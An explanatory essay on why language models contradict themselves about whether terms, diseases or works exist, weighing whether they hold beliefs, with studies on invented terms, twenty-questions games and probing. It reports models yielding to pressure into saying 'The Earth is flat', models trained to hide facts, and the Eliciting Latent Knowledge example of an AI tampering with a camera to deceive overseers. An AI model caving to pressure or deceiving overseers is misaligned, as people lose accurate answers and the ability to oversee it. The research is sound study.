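# When a language model contradicts itself about whether something exists, and what this shows about its beliefs

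## What an unstable answer about existence is

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting what comes next. People sometimes ask these models whether a disease, book, legal term or battle is real, and the answers do not always agree. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash about 1,060 invented technical terms in the style of "pericline circuit". It treated about 6% of them as real when asked whether they existed, and about 42% when asked what they meant. So for more than a third of the terms, the model must have denied or doubted the term when asked whether it existed but defined it when asked what it meant.

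An existence question is a question about whether a named thing, term, work, event or person is real. Answer instability means that a model gives incompatible answers to the same existence question across repeats, phrasings, conversation turns or dates. When a model's answers conflict in this way, the question of which one it believes may have no answer.

### How a model arrives at a yes or a no

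A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate step then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities, and temperature is the setting that controls how random the pick is.

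Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" a probability of 0.2. At temperature 1 the program uses those numbers as they are. At temperature 0.5 it squares them and rescales, which gives about 0.94 and 0.06. At temperature 2 it takes square roots instead, which gives about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature zero it always picks "Yes". A "Yes" at temperature zero therefore looks the same whether the underlying probability was 0.51 or 0.99. (Real services can vary slightly even at zero, for numerical reasons.)

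The context is everything the model has as input when it answers, including the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any attached documents. A session is one conversation. Two sessions with the same model use the same fixed parameters, but text typed in one is not available in the other unless the product has a memory feature. Many products also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents, for instance by web search, and add them to the context before the model answers. As the model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. Researchers can record these and look for information that the answer leaves out.

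In linguistics, a presupposition is something a person takes for granted in asking a question. Asking "When was X founded?" presupposes that X exists, and so, usually, does asking "What does X mean?" A labelling guide in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) uses the old example "Who is the king of France now?", which presupposes that France has a king. The guide lists "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" as free of presuppositions because it assumes nothing beyond the existence of the book. Ignoring that assumption is sensible for most purposes, but not when the subject is whether something exists.

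Models often go along with a false presupposition. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a deployed model running on the user's own device made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for some property of a nonexistent thing. The model was rarely too cautious, refusing only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, Google's AI Overview, the automatic answer above its search results, explained the made-up idiom "You can't lick a badger twice" as a saying about not fooling someone a second time. This explanation is a fairly good guess at what the phrase would mean if people used it.

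### Four ways for the answer to change

The simplest kind of unstable answer is one that changes when the same prompt is sent to the same model in a fresh session. Models differ a lot in how consistent they are under this test. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted how 340 survey respondents had answered two questions, ten times for each respondent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs, GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash reached at least 0.97 on both. Predicting a stranger's opinion is different from recalling a fact, so these scores don't carry over to factual questions, but they are enough to reject the general claim that language models are unstable under repetition. This kind of variation also occurs outside factual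 answers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites earlier work in which models switched between refusing and obeying the same harmful request as the random seed and temperature changed.

Answers also change when a question is reworded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used deterministic decoding to rule out sampling as the cause. They had one model paraphrase factual and mathematical questions, discarded paraphrases too close to the original wording, and ran two automatic checks that the meaning was preserved. Human annotators agreed with the result for 92–98% of the pairs they saw. Across 13 models, none newer than 2025, rewording changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. Overall accuracy typically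 moved by five percentage points or less, so a benchmark score can stay nearly the same while individual answers change.

Wording can also change what a question assumes. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that the model Minerva-7B corrects a falsehood when asked about it but accepts the same falsehood when a prompt merely assumes it. The model answered 29 of 125 misleadingly framed prompts wrongly. An earlier benchmark by the same researchers had produced a much higher error rate. The paper attributes the difference to the design of the new set, in which every prompt ended by asking for the fact in question and so invited the model to correct the mistake.

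A model's answer can also change across the turns of one conversation. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked a question and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns at temperature zero, with no new evidence. On mathematical word problems, "Think again" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. Accuracy moved by no more than 2.8% when they repeated the question instead, so the pressure caused the drop. They also fitted a simple model of the process. If a right answer turns wrong with probability *a* at each turn, and a wrong one turns right with probability *b*, the long-run share of right answers is *b*/(*a* + *b*), which does not depend on the first answer.

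Lastly, answers change across dates and versions. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and published two blog posts and two preprints about it. One preprint stated that the entire paper was made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. After press coverage of the experiment in 2026, several chatbots began giving corrected answers.

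A snapshot is one fixed state of a deployed system, made up of its model version, instructions and searchable documents. The term is needed to properly compare answers from different dates. Retrieval drift is a change in answers caused by a change in the documents fetched, while the model stays the same. Someone who sees only the answers may be unable to tell retrieval drift from a change of model version.

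Real reversals tend to involve several of these changes at once. Someone who gets a yes in March and a no in June has usually also started a new session, worded the question differently and used an updated product. Osmanovic Thunström's own test had the same problem. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls that a description of the symptoms first brought up conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania appeared only after several more turns had ruled those out, so a single question about pink eyelids would have shown nothing wrong.

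### What the question is about

A reversal means different things depending on what sort of thing the name stands for, if it stands for anything.

- Obscure but real things, such as a minor festival or a rare syndrome. The right answer is yes, but the training text may contain the name only a handful of times. Models treat rare real names much as they treat invented ones, as Jung and Gonen also found.
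- Plausible names with no bearer. Fabricated references are the familiar case. *CiteAnchor* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model, without search, whether a cited work exists. It counts a plausible title that nobody wrote as fake, and also a real title under the wrong authors' names, but not a real paper with its year off by one. Even here somebody had to decide how wrong a description can be before it describes nothing.
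- Things that many people misremember, like the seahorse emoji, which plenty of people recall from phones that never had it. The training text then contains sincere testimony for the wrong answer.
- Fictional things. Bikini Bottom is a city in the Pacific Ocean in a cartoon, and not otherwise. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, separate such familiar fictions from freshly coined names like "Norminsk", and the separation matters. When they placed a hundred statements about coined things in the prompt, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Familiar fictions generally did less harm.
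- Things newer than the training data. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) tested GPT-4o on invented expressions and also on "got rizz", "skibidi toilet" and "brat summer", which were all over the internet but probably scarce in what the model had learned from. A "no" to one of these may simply be out of date.

### Why existence is a hard case

The answers to most factual questions are written down somewhere. Many people have written that Canberra is the capital of Australia. But hardly anyone writes that there is no such thing as a pericline circuit, because people could write endless sentences like that and have no reason to. The exceptions are hoaxes and popular myths that someone has debunked. For anything else that doesn't exist, a model has to infer its absence from not recognising the name.

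That inference is weak in both directions. A real thing can be too rare to recognise, and an invented name can feel familiar because its parts are. Recognition is also easy to create, since four documents were enough for bixonimania. The word now has a Wikipedia entry as well, so a model that recognises it can still be wrong about whether it refers to a hoax or a disease.

Base rates also matter. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the names people ask about are real, and that a model fails to recognise 20% of the real names and 90% of the invented ones. Out of 1,000 names, it will fail to recognise 190 real ones and 45 invented ones, so about four in five unrecognised names are real. Accepting the user's presupposition that a name is real is therefore a defensible policy for everyday questions, though it is a terrible one for a test that uses only invented names.

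Researchers also have to infer that a term doesn't exist from failing to find it. Jung and Gonen counted a term as nonexistent if they found no exact match for it in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When they then used a model with search to check 2,260 of the terms they had invented, it flagged 4.6% as existing.

### Stability is not truth

A model's answers can be stable, meaning that they agree with each other, and still be wrong every time. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) recounts an early study in which ChatGPT, prompted again, repeated the same fabricated titles with different years and database numbers. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each model and prompt five times over a set of exam questions, found that overall scores barely changed, and warned against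 confusing this stability with correctness. *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), makes the same point and also found no agreed definition of consistency.

Repeating a question is a poor way to check an answer. Contradictory answers prove that at least one of them is wrong, but matching answers are little evidence that the model is right.

How often should one expect a contradiction? Let *p* be the chance that a model answers "yes" to some existence question in a fresh session, and suppose that two sessions are independent. They disagree if the first gives yes and the second no, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The total is

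2*p*(1 − *p*).

The chance that two sessions contradict each other is 0.095 for *p* = 0.95, 0.32 for *p* = 0.8, and 0.5, the maximum, for *p* = 0.5. So a model that answers yes 95% of the time will still contradict itself in nearly one pair of sessions out of ten, and over ten sessions it has about a 40% chance of answering no at least once. A screenshot of two opposite answers could therefore come from a model that strongly favours one answer or from one that gives each answer half the time.

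The formula gives the same value for *p* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.05, so the disagreement rate alone does not show which answer the model gives more often, or whether that answer is correct. An average over many questions is also ambiguous. A rate of 0.095 could mean that every question has *p* = 0.95, or that 19% of the questions have *p* = 0.5 and the rest always get the same answer. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which is false within a single conversation because the first answer is part of the context for the second.

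### Four readings

People draw very different conclusions from these reversals.

- The model has no belief about the thing, and each answer is just text that was likely given the prompt.
- The model has a stable belief, and at least one of its answers misreports it.
- The model has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a yes and a no can both come out of the same middling confidence.
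- The model has different beliefs in different contexts, and each answer reports whichever one its context brings up.

The definition of "belief" should not decide between these in advance. Dies and colleagues count a statement as believed when the model labels it true, or when a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, does so. They add that unified criteria for belief in language models remain underdeveloped. A single label is not enough for existence questions, because the labels keep changing. A broader working definition is that a model believes X exists if its answers, actions and internal processing fit together, over some range of situations, as if "X exists" were one of its premises. This leaves open whether any model meets the condition, whether a model can meet it partially, and how wide the range of situations has to be.

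## The view that unstable answers show there is no belief

Some people who study language models think that if a model says something exists in one session and denies it in the next, it has no belief either way, and neither answer is the one it really meant. One argument for this view is that nothing so unstable deserves to be called a belief. The other is based on how models produce text, and would apply even if they never contradicted themselves.

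### The argument from inconsistency

The argument from unstable answers goes roughly like this:

1. A belief survives a trivial change of wording.
2. A belief combines with other beliefs. Anyone who believes that bixonimania is a disease will expect some people to have it.
3. A belief doesn't disappear without a reason, such as new evidence.
4. Models' answers about what exists often fail these conditions.
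5. So in those cases the models believe nothing.

A fair amount of evidence supports step 4. Gemini defined invented terms but denied that they existed when asked directly, and an older Gemini model abandoned right answers when told only "Think again".

The requirement that beliefs combine comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose position is called holism. On this view, someone who says "Madrid is a capital" but doesn't think that Madrid is a city or that Spain is a country has no belief about Madrid, because nothing ties the words to Madrid. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explains that Davidson and David Lewis made coherence a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all. But Davidson required only that a system of beliefs be largely coherent, so a model could reverse itself about a few obscure syndromes and still meet his standard.

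The demand that beliefs resist revision draws on W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian's book *The Web of Belief*, which describes beliefs as a network. Beliefs at the edge are easy to give up, but giving up one near the middle means changing many others that depend on it. This limits the support the demand gives to the no-belief view, because the belief that a minor festival exists is about as near the edge as a belief can be. A fair test of whether a model's beliefs resist revision would challenge a central belief.

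*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats a technique for measuring beliefs as unreliable if superficial changes of phrasing give very different results. But an unreliable measurement doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. A thermometer whose reading changes every time someone tilts it is broken, but the room still has a temperature. To conclude that there is no belief, one has to add something like Davidson's view that having beliefs consists in being open to a coherent interpretation, with no further hidden fact to measure. People who reject that view can accept all the evidence of instability and still think that a belief is there.

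### Attacks on central facts

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, ran the test on five central facts: the Earth is not flat, the Apollo landings happened, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and the capital of Spain is Madrid rather than Barcelona. They admit that the fact about Madrid is the least central. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, at temperature zero, with five fresh conversations for each model and fact.

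Each conversation opened with the false claim, which the model rejected. The tester then pushed back without offering any evidence about the claim itself. At times the tester said that friends trust each other, so the model should trust the tester and not its training data. The tester also argued that a model only repeats patterns in its data and so can't know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and commented on its debating habits instead of answering its points.

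All 16 models gave way at some point. A DeepSeek model ended one exchange with "Just you and me. The Earth is flat." The October models usually took three to eight turns, and all eight gave way under personal pressure alone. Some of the February models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted personal pressure and gave way only to the sceptical arguments or the comments on their debating.

We don't know how often the models yielded, because Sokol and colleagues counted a model as yielding if it did so in at least one run out of five. A model that held firm four times was therefore counted the same as one that yielded every time. They also grouped suspending judgment with endorsing the falsehood. In one of their examples, GPT-4o only called it "reasonable" to accept the user's claim about the Moon landing. They didn't challenge any peripheral facts for comparison, so the study can't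 show whether models hold on to central facts more firmly than peripheral ones.

One detail of how the models gave in does favour the no-belief view. A person who can't refute the argument that life might be a dream normally goes on believing that the furniture around them exists. When the models gave in, none held on to the fact in this way. Each accepted the step from "I can't validate my own reasoning" to doubt about the particular fact. Still, a model that writes "The Earth is flat" after many turns of being told to write exactly that sentence may only be complying, and Sokol and colleagues say that their method can't exclude this. They conclude that the five facts did not work as core beliefs under these conditions, and leave open whether models have beliefs of other kinds.

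### The role-play account

The other argument for the no-belief view does not depend on contradictions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the base model, a language model trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. To make a chatbot from it, a developer puts a short script before the conversation, describing a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The model then continues the text as that character would speak. Asked for the capital of France, it produces "Paris" because the character would say that.

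Shanahan and colleagues describe a language model as holding a "superposition" of characters instead of settling on one. They mean a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, which narrows with each new line. On this view, a character can have beliefs in the way that Hamlet has them, but the system that generates the characters has no beliefs and no true voice of its own.

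Applied to invented terms, the account might be that the model answers each question as a character would in the kind of text the question resembles. "Does a pericline circuit exist?" resembles a line from a fact-check, where a knowledgeable character will often answer no, while "What does pericline circuit mean?" resembles a line from a tutorial, where a knowledgeable tutor supplies a definition. Both answers are in character, so on this account there is no conflict to explain.

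But Shanahan and colleagues would deny literal belief about Paris too, where the answers never waver, so unstable answers illustrate their account but are not evidence for it. They also propose a test for telling two kinds of falsehood apart, which is to regenerate the answer many times. The answers will vary widely if the model is making something up, but will barely vary if it is role-playing an honest person with outdated information, such as one who thinks France, the 2018 winner, is still the football world champion. So even on this account, having wrong information about a name differs from improvising about it, whether or not anyone calls the difference "belief". The account is also about base models. Shanahan and colleagues thought it unclear how far further training would affect the role-play metaphor, and today's chatbots have all had a lot of such training.

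### Does the model pick anything in twenty questions?

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate superposition with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. They say that when a chatbot claims to have thought of an object, it has picked nothing and makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start.

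*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a proof. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached "_at", and both "cat" and "bat" fit everything so far. The player guesses C. The correct answer is yes if the secret is "cat" and no if it is "bat". But the model's only input is the conversation, which is identical in the two cases, so its probability of saying yes is the same in both, and it can't be reliably correct in both. A model that sees only the public conversation therefore can't answer reliably from a secret that the conversation leaves open.

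In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two models playing each other. One was given a list of ten numbers, or ten named things, and told to choose one secretly. The other asked yes/no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy only, asked for the index of the chosen item. The model with the secret ran at temperature zero. The table shows the share of turns at which the reported choice changed.

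| Model | Ten numbers | Ten named things |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Every model in the table changed its reported choice at least once in at least 95% of games. GPT-4o's case most resembles a superposition, because an automatic judge found no contradictions in its yes/no answers even though its reported choice kept changing.

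Luo and colleagues call the choice a model reports its "internal belief state" and conclude that this state drifts. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that the model may never have held a choice that could drift. He told two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose one of ten options secretly and respond only with "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When he asked for the choice afterwards, the answers spread over all ten options, and repeated questioning produced drift like Luo and colleagues'. When he wrote "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" into the context, the models assigned that option about 99.9% probability and the drift fell to essentially zero.

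Luo and colleagues' training experiment fits this reading. They trained a small Qwen model to keep its reported choice close to its first report, and the rate at which the reported choice changed fell from 37% to 14%. But the judge still found contradictions in every game, as it had before the training. If the report had described something guiding the yes/no answers, making the report more stable should also have made the answers more consistent.

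In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and then asked, in separate trials, "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. If a model has picked a number and answers honestly, its chance of answering yes to each question is the chance that it picked that number, so the ten chances must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models they added up to 0.05 or less, because those models answered no to nearly everything. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were judging how likely each guess was to be right, and a single guess is usually wrong. A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model picked a number either. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

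Some contradictions in these games have causes other than a missing choice, though. In a longer game about the size, weight and hardness of objects, GPT-4o answered 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of trials. Even when Huang and colleagues reminded it of the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it succeeded in only 27.5%.

The failure persists in recent products. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports five games, played in November 2026, in which ChatGPT Voice had to choose a five-digit number and score guesses at it. In every game it said it had chosen a number, then contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT scored it as two digits correct.

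They also simulated a host that never picks a number but always gives an answer that fits at least one remaining number. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host that had picked one. So consistent answers don't prove that a choice exists. A model that answers inconsistently may also still be capable of holding a choice. Models do much better when they have a private place to write. When Baldelli and colleagues let models keep their hidden reasoning from turn to turn, the share of consistent Hangman games rose from 2–12% to 82–98%.

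All of this supports what Shanahan and colleagues say about secret objects, but it doesn't apply directly to questions about existence. A secret choice belongs to one conversation, and it isn't kept anywhere unless the system provides a place to store it. Whatever a model has learned about Canberra, however, is in its parameters, which are the same in every session. The secret-object case does give a reason for caution about asking a model what it believed earlier. If it answers that it had always known bixonimania was a hoax, it composed that answer after reading the new question, and the answer may not describe anything that was there before.

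### Indifference to truth

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) makes a different argument, based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. The paper argues that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in at least this sense, even when it is accurate, because the system's purpose is to produce text that looks like a person's. An explanation of a nonexistent circuit would then be normal output, and "hallucination" would be the wrong word for it, since the system hasn't misperceived anything.

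However, a speaker can be indifferent to truth and still have beliefs. A car salesman who will say anything about a car's mileage still believes that the car exists. The no-belief view therefore also requires the claim that models contain no state that truth governs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes a false belief as defective simply because it is false. Someone who falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant may gain confidence in the kitchen, but the belief is still defective. One could argue that prediction training, by contrast, corrects a model for failing to predict the text, whether or not the text is true.

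The contrast between what is true and what is likely to appear in text is less sharp than it looks. Much of the text that models learn from is people reporting facts, so a model whose internal states track the facts will often predict that text better. Developers also train chatbots further to give correct answers. For a well-documented place like Canberra, the true claims are nearly the same as the likely ones. They differ more for hoaxes and for names that almost nobody has written about, so the charge that models are indifferent to truth is strongest in those cases.

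### People change their answers too

If giving different answers to reworded questions shows a lack of belief, many people lack beliefs. In *Experiments in Wording Questions*, Donald Rugg (1941) reported that 62% of Americans polled thought the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% thought it should forbid them. People also answer questions that have false presuppositions. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980) asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and about a third gave an opinion.

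Defenders of the no-belief view can accept these results, because survey researchers have sometimes drawn the same conclusion about people. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) found that many respondents changed sides between interviews almost as if at random, and concluded that they had no real opinion on the issue. The same conclusion seems right for people who gave opinions on the Public Affairs Act, although someone else might say that they half-believed in it. But Converse didn't conclude that his respondents had no opinions about anything, and they still knew ordinary facts such as where they lived.

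The same restriction should apply to models. A model's failure on "pericline circuit" doesn't show whether it has beliefs about Canberra, and the evidence suggests that models treat the two differently. Sokol and colleagues cite Moore and colleagues' finding that models are reasonably consistent across rewording and translation on simple factual topics, and less so on controversial ones. The contrast that Dies and colleagues found between coined names and familiar fictions also supports this. The argument from inconsistency is therefore plausible for invented terms but weak for famous facts when it is applied one name at a time.

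Some philosophers would go further and say that models believe the famous facts. *Are language models rational?* argues that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and that they therefore have beliefs, since knowledge is a kind of belief. Shanahan and colleagues would reject the first step, since on their account the model only plays the role of someone who knows. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) avoids that dispute by taking a behaviourist approach, which attributes beliefs to a model based on its inputs and outputs. It found that larger Mistral models gave somewhat more coherent answers, but cautions that question-answering provides only limited evidence about belief.

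But coherent answers don't prove that a model has beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that many things other than belief are coherent, including a record of what most Westerners believe. A model that contained only such a record would answer consistently about Paris and Canberra. Its answers about popular mistakes would reveal the difference, because it would say that the seahorse emoji exists as consistently as it answers about Paris.

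## The view that a stable belief lies behind unstable answers

The opposite view is that a model which contradicts itself about whether something exists has held one belief throughout, and at least one of its answers misreports that belief. On this view, Gemini has concluded that pericline circuits don't exist, and its answer to a direct question reports that belief. A request for a definition triggers a habit of giving definitions, so the belief doesn't affect the answer. A trained tendency to please would have the same effect, since the request presupposes that the term means something.

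Models can fail to report information they have. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models whose developers trained them to suppress facts about some real events. These models often state falsehoods about the events but occasionally answer truthfully, and no technique removed all the false answers. But nobody trained Gemini to hide the truth about pericline circuits, so that case needs separate evidence.

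### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, posed the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes a hypothetical AI that runs a vault with a diamond in it. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

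If the AI correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because of tampering, it must represent the tampering somewhere. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that a model holds internally whether or not it appears in the model's answers. One could try to extract it by training an extra part of the network, called the reporter, to read the AI's internal computations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply reliable training answers only for cases where they understand what happened. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly in cases they don't understand.

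Two different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and people can't supply reliable training answers for those cases. If people also make mistakes in the easy cases, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

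The same problem arises for chatbots, since developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that such training may not favor true answers over answers the questioner thinks are true. A direct translator and a human simulator would give the same answers about Canberra, but they might differ about bixonimania. A direct translator that had learned of the hoax would say so, while a human simulator might answer like a hurried reader who saw a medical-sounding name in a preprint and took it for real.

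A human simulator could also contradict itself if the person it simulates changes with the question. Someone who asks whether pericline circuits exist probably has doubts, whereas someone who asks what the term means probably doesn't. Its answers could then change while the latent verdict stayed the same.

The vault's AI has to represent the tampering to predict correctly, but a language model can predict the next word of a tutorial on pericline circuits without having settled whether they exist. So the vault example explains how an AI could have a verdict without reporting it, but it gives no reason to think that a language model has a verdict about every name.

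### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure whether models hold more factual information than their answers show. Suppose that some scoring method gives every candidate answer to a question a number. They define the model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, as

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer),

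averaged over the ways of phrasing the question. An external method uses only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of generating the answer, or its probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher *K* than every external one.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The example has two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, and the probability of "True" did so in five. A probe trained on other questions did so in all eight.

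The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

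That last result is a problem for anyone trying to find out what a model knows by asking it repeatedly. But it doesn't show that a stable belief lies behind unstable answers, because Gekhman and colleagues used only one phrasing of each question. They also didn't check related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows Paris is in France.

Ranking an answer first is also different from accepting it. The probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a 0.465 chance of being correct, which is slightly less than even. Existence questions have only two answers, so to say that a model has a verdict on whether a pericline circuit exists, one needs to know whether it classes the term as real, and not only that it ranks the term below "transistor".

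### How much of it is hidden?

Some of the information that probes find is also visible in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered "YES" every time, but it usually favoured "YES" by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had a 0.887 chance of having the wider margin, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A probe scored 0.964 on the same measure.

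So most of the information had reached the output, but the margins were all so high that the model answered "YES" even when the margin was at its lowest. Subtracting a single fitted number from every margin raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, with 8 billion parameters, the probe outperformed the margin by only 0.008.

Villuri and colleagues also varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. When the answer words had ordinary meanings, accuracy depended mostly on how far the margins shifted as a group, while their ranking changed much less. This is a plausible explanation of how a stable belief could produce unstable answers. If two ways of asking whether something exists shift the margins by different amounts, the answer can flip even though the model still ranks the name the same way against other names.

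In this account, however, only a ranking stays fixed, and a ranking alone doesn't determine whether the model counts a given thing as real. A model could always treat "pericline circuit" as less likely to be real than "Canberra" without having any fixed point at which "less likely" becomes "not real". Villuri and colleagues could work out where to put the cut-off because they knew that half the conclusions were valid. Someone who asks a chatbot about a single strange name has no such information. A shifted cut-off also doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, since *K* depends only on the ranking of the answers.

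There is other evidence that a model can represent its verdict separately from what it reports. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) tested this on one kind of existence question, whether a mathematical problem has a solution. It used one probe for whether the problem was solvable and another for what the model said about it, and found that the two probes picked up distinct patterns in the activations. What the model said was easier to read from the activations than whether the problem was solvable.

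The evidence that activations contain much extra information is weaker for names. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), one task depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. Adding activations to the output signals raised the error-detection score by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model, where 1 is perfect. The identifier alone already gave a score of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

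*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a clearer gap between a model's probabilities and its wording. Judged by the probabilities that a classical Chinese language model gave to the text, fabricated historical events were 2.39 times as surprising as real ones. Yet the model's answers sounded no less certain about the fabricated events. They even contained more expressions of uncertainty when the questions were within its knowledge, because classical writers used them as a matter of style. But partly fabricated events were more surprising than wholly fabricated ones, so surprise can't be a simple measure of whether something happened.

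### Knowing the facts and not using them

Researchers can also look for a stable belief by asking about the relevant facts separately. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists and then adds a fact that rules one out. In one example, the model must say whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein won that prize and whether Witten did. The models had no web search.

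With its reasoning set low, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 699 times (23.9%). In 60.66% of those errors, it had answered both questions correctly when asked them separately. With little or no reasoning, the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models had also answered both correctly in more than half of their errors, although Gemini made only 73 errors.

Luck explains very few of the cases in which Claude got both facts right. The two separate questions always have opposite answers, so a model that always says yes gets exactly one right. A model that guesses at random gets both right about as often as it gets both wrong, but Claude got both right 2,233 times and both wrong only 25 times. It might still have had only a weak leaning towards the right answers in some cases.

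A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors either, since Claude chose wrongly in 17.4% of cases when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and in 34.2% of the other cases. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, its error rate fell to 0.17%. So Claude could compare two scientists well enough, but it often failed to recall the deciding fact without the profiles.

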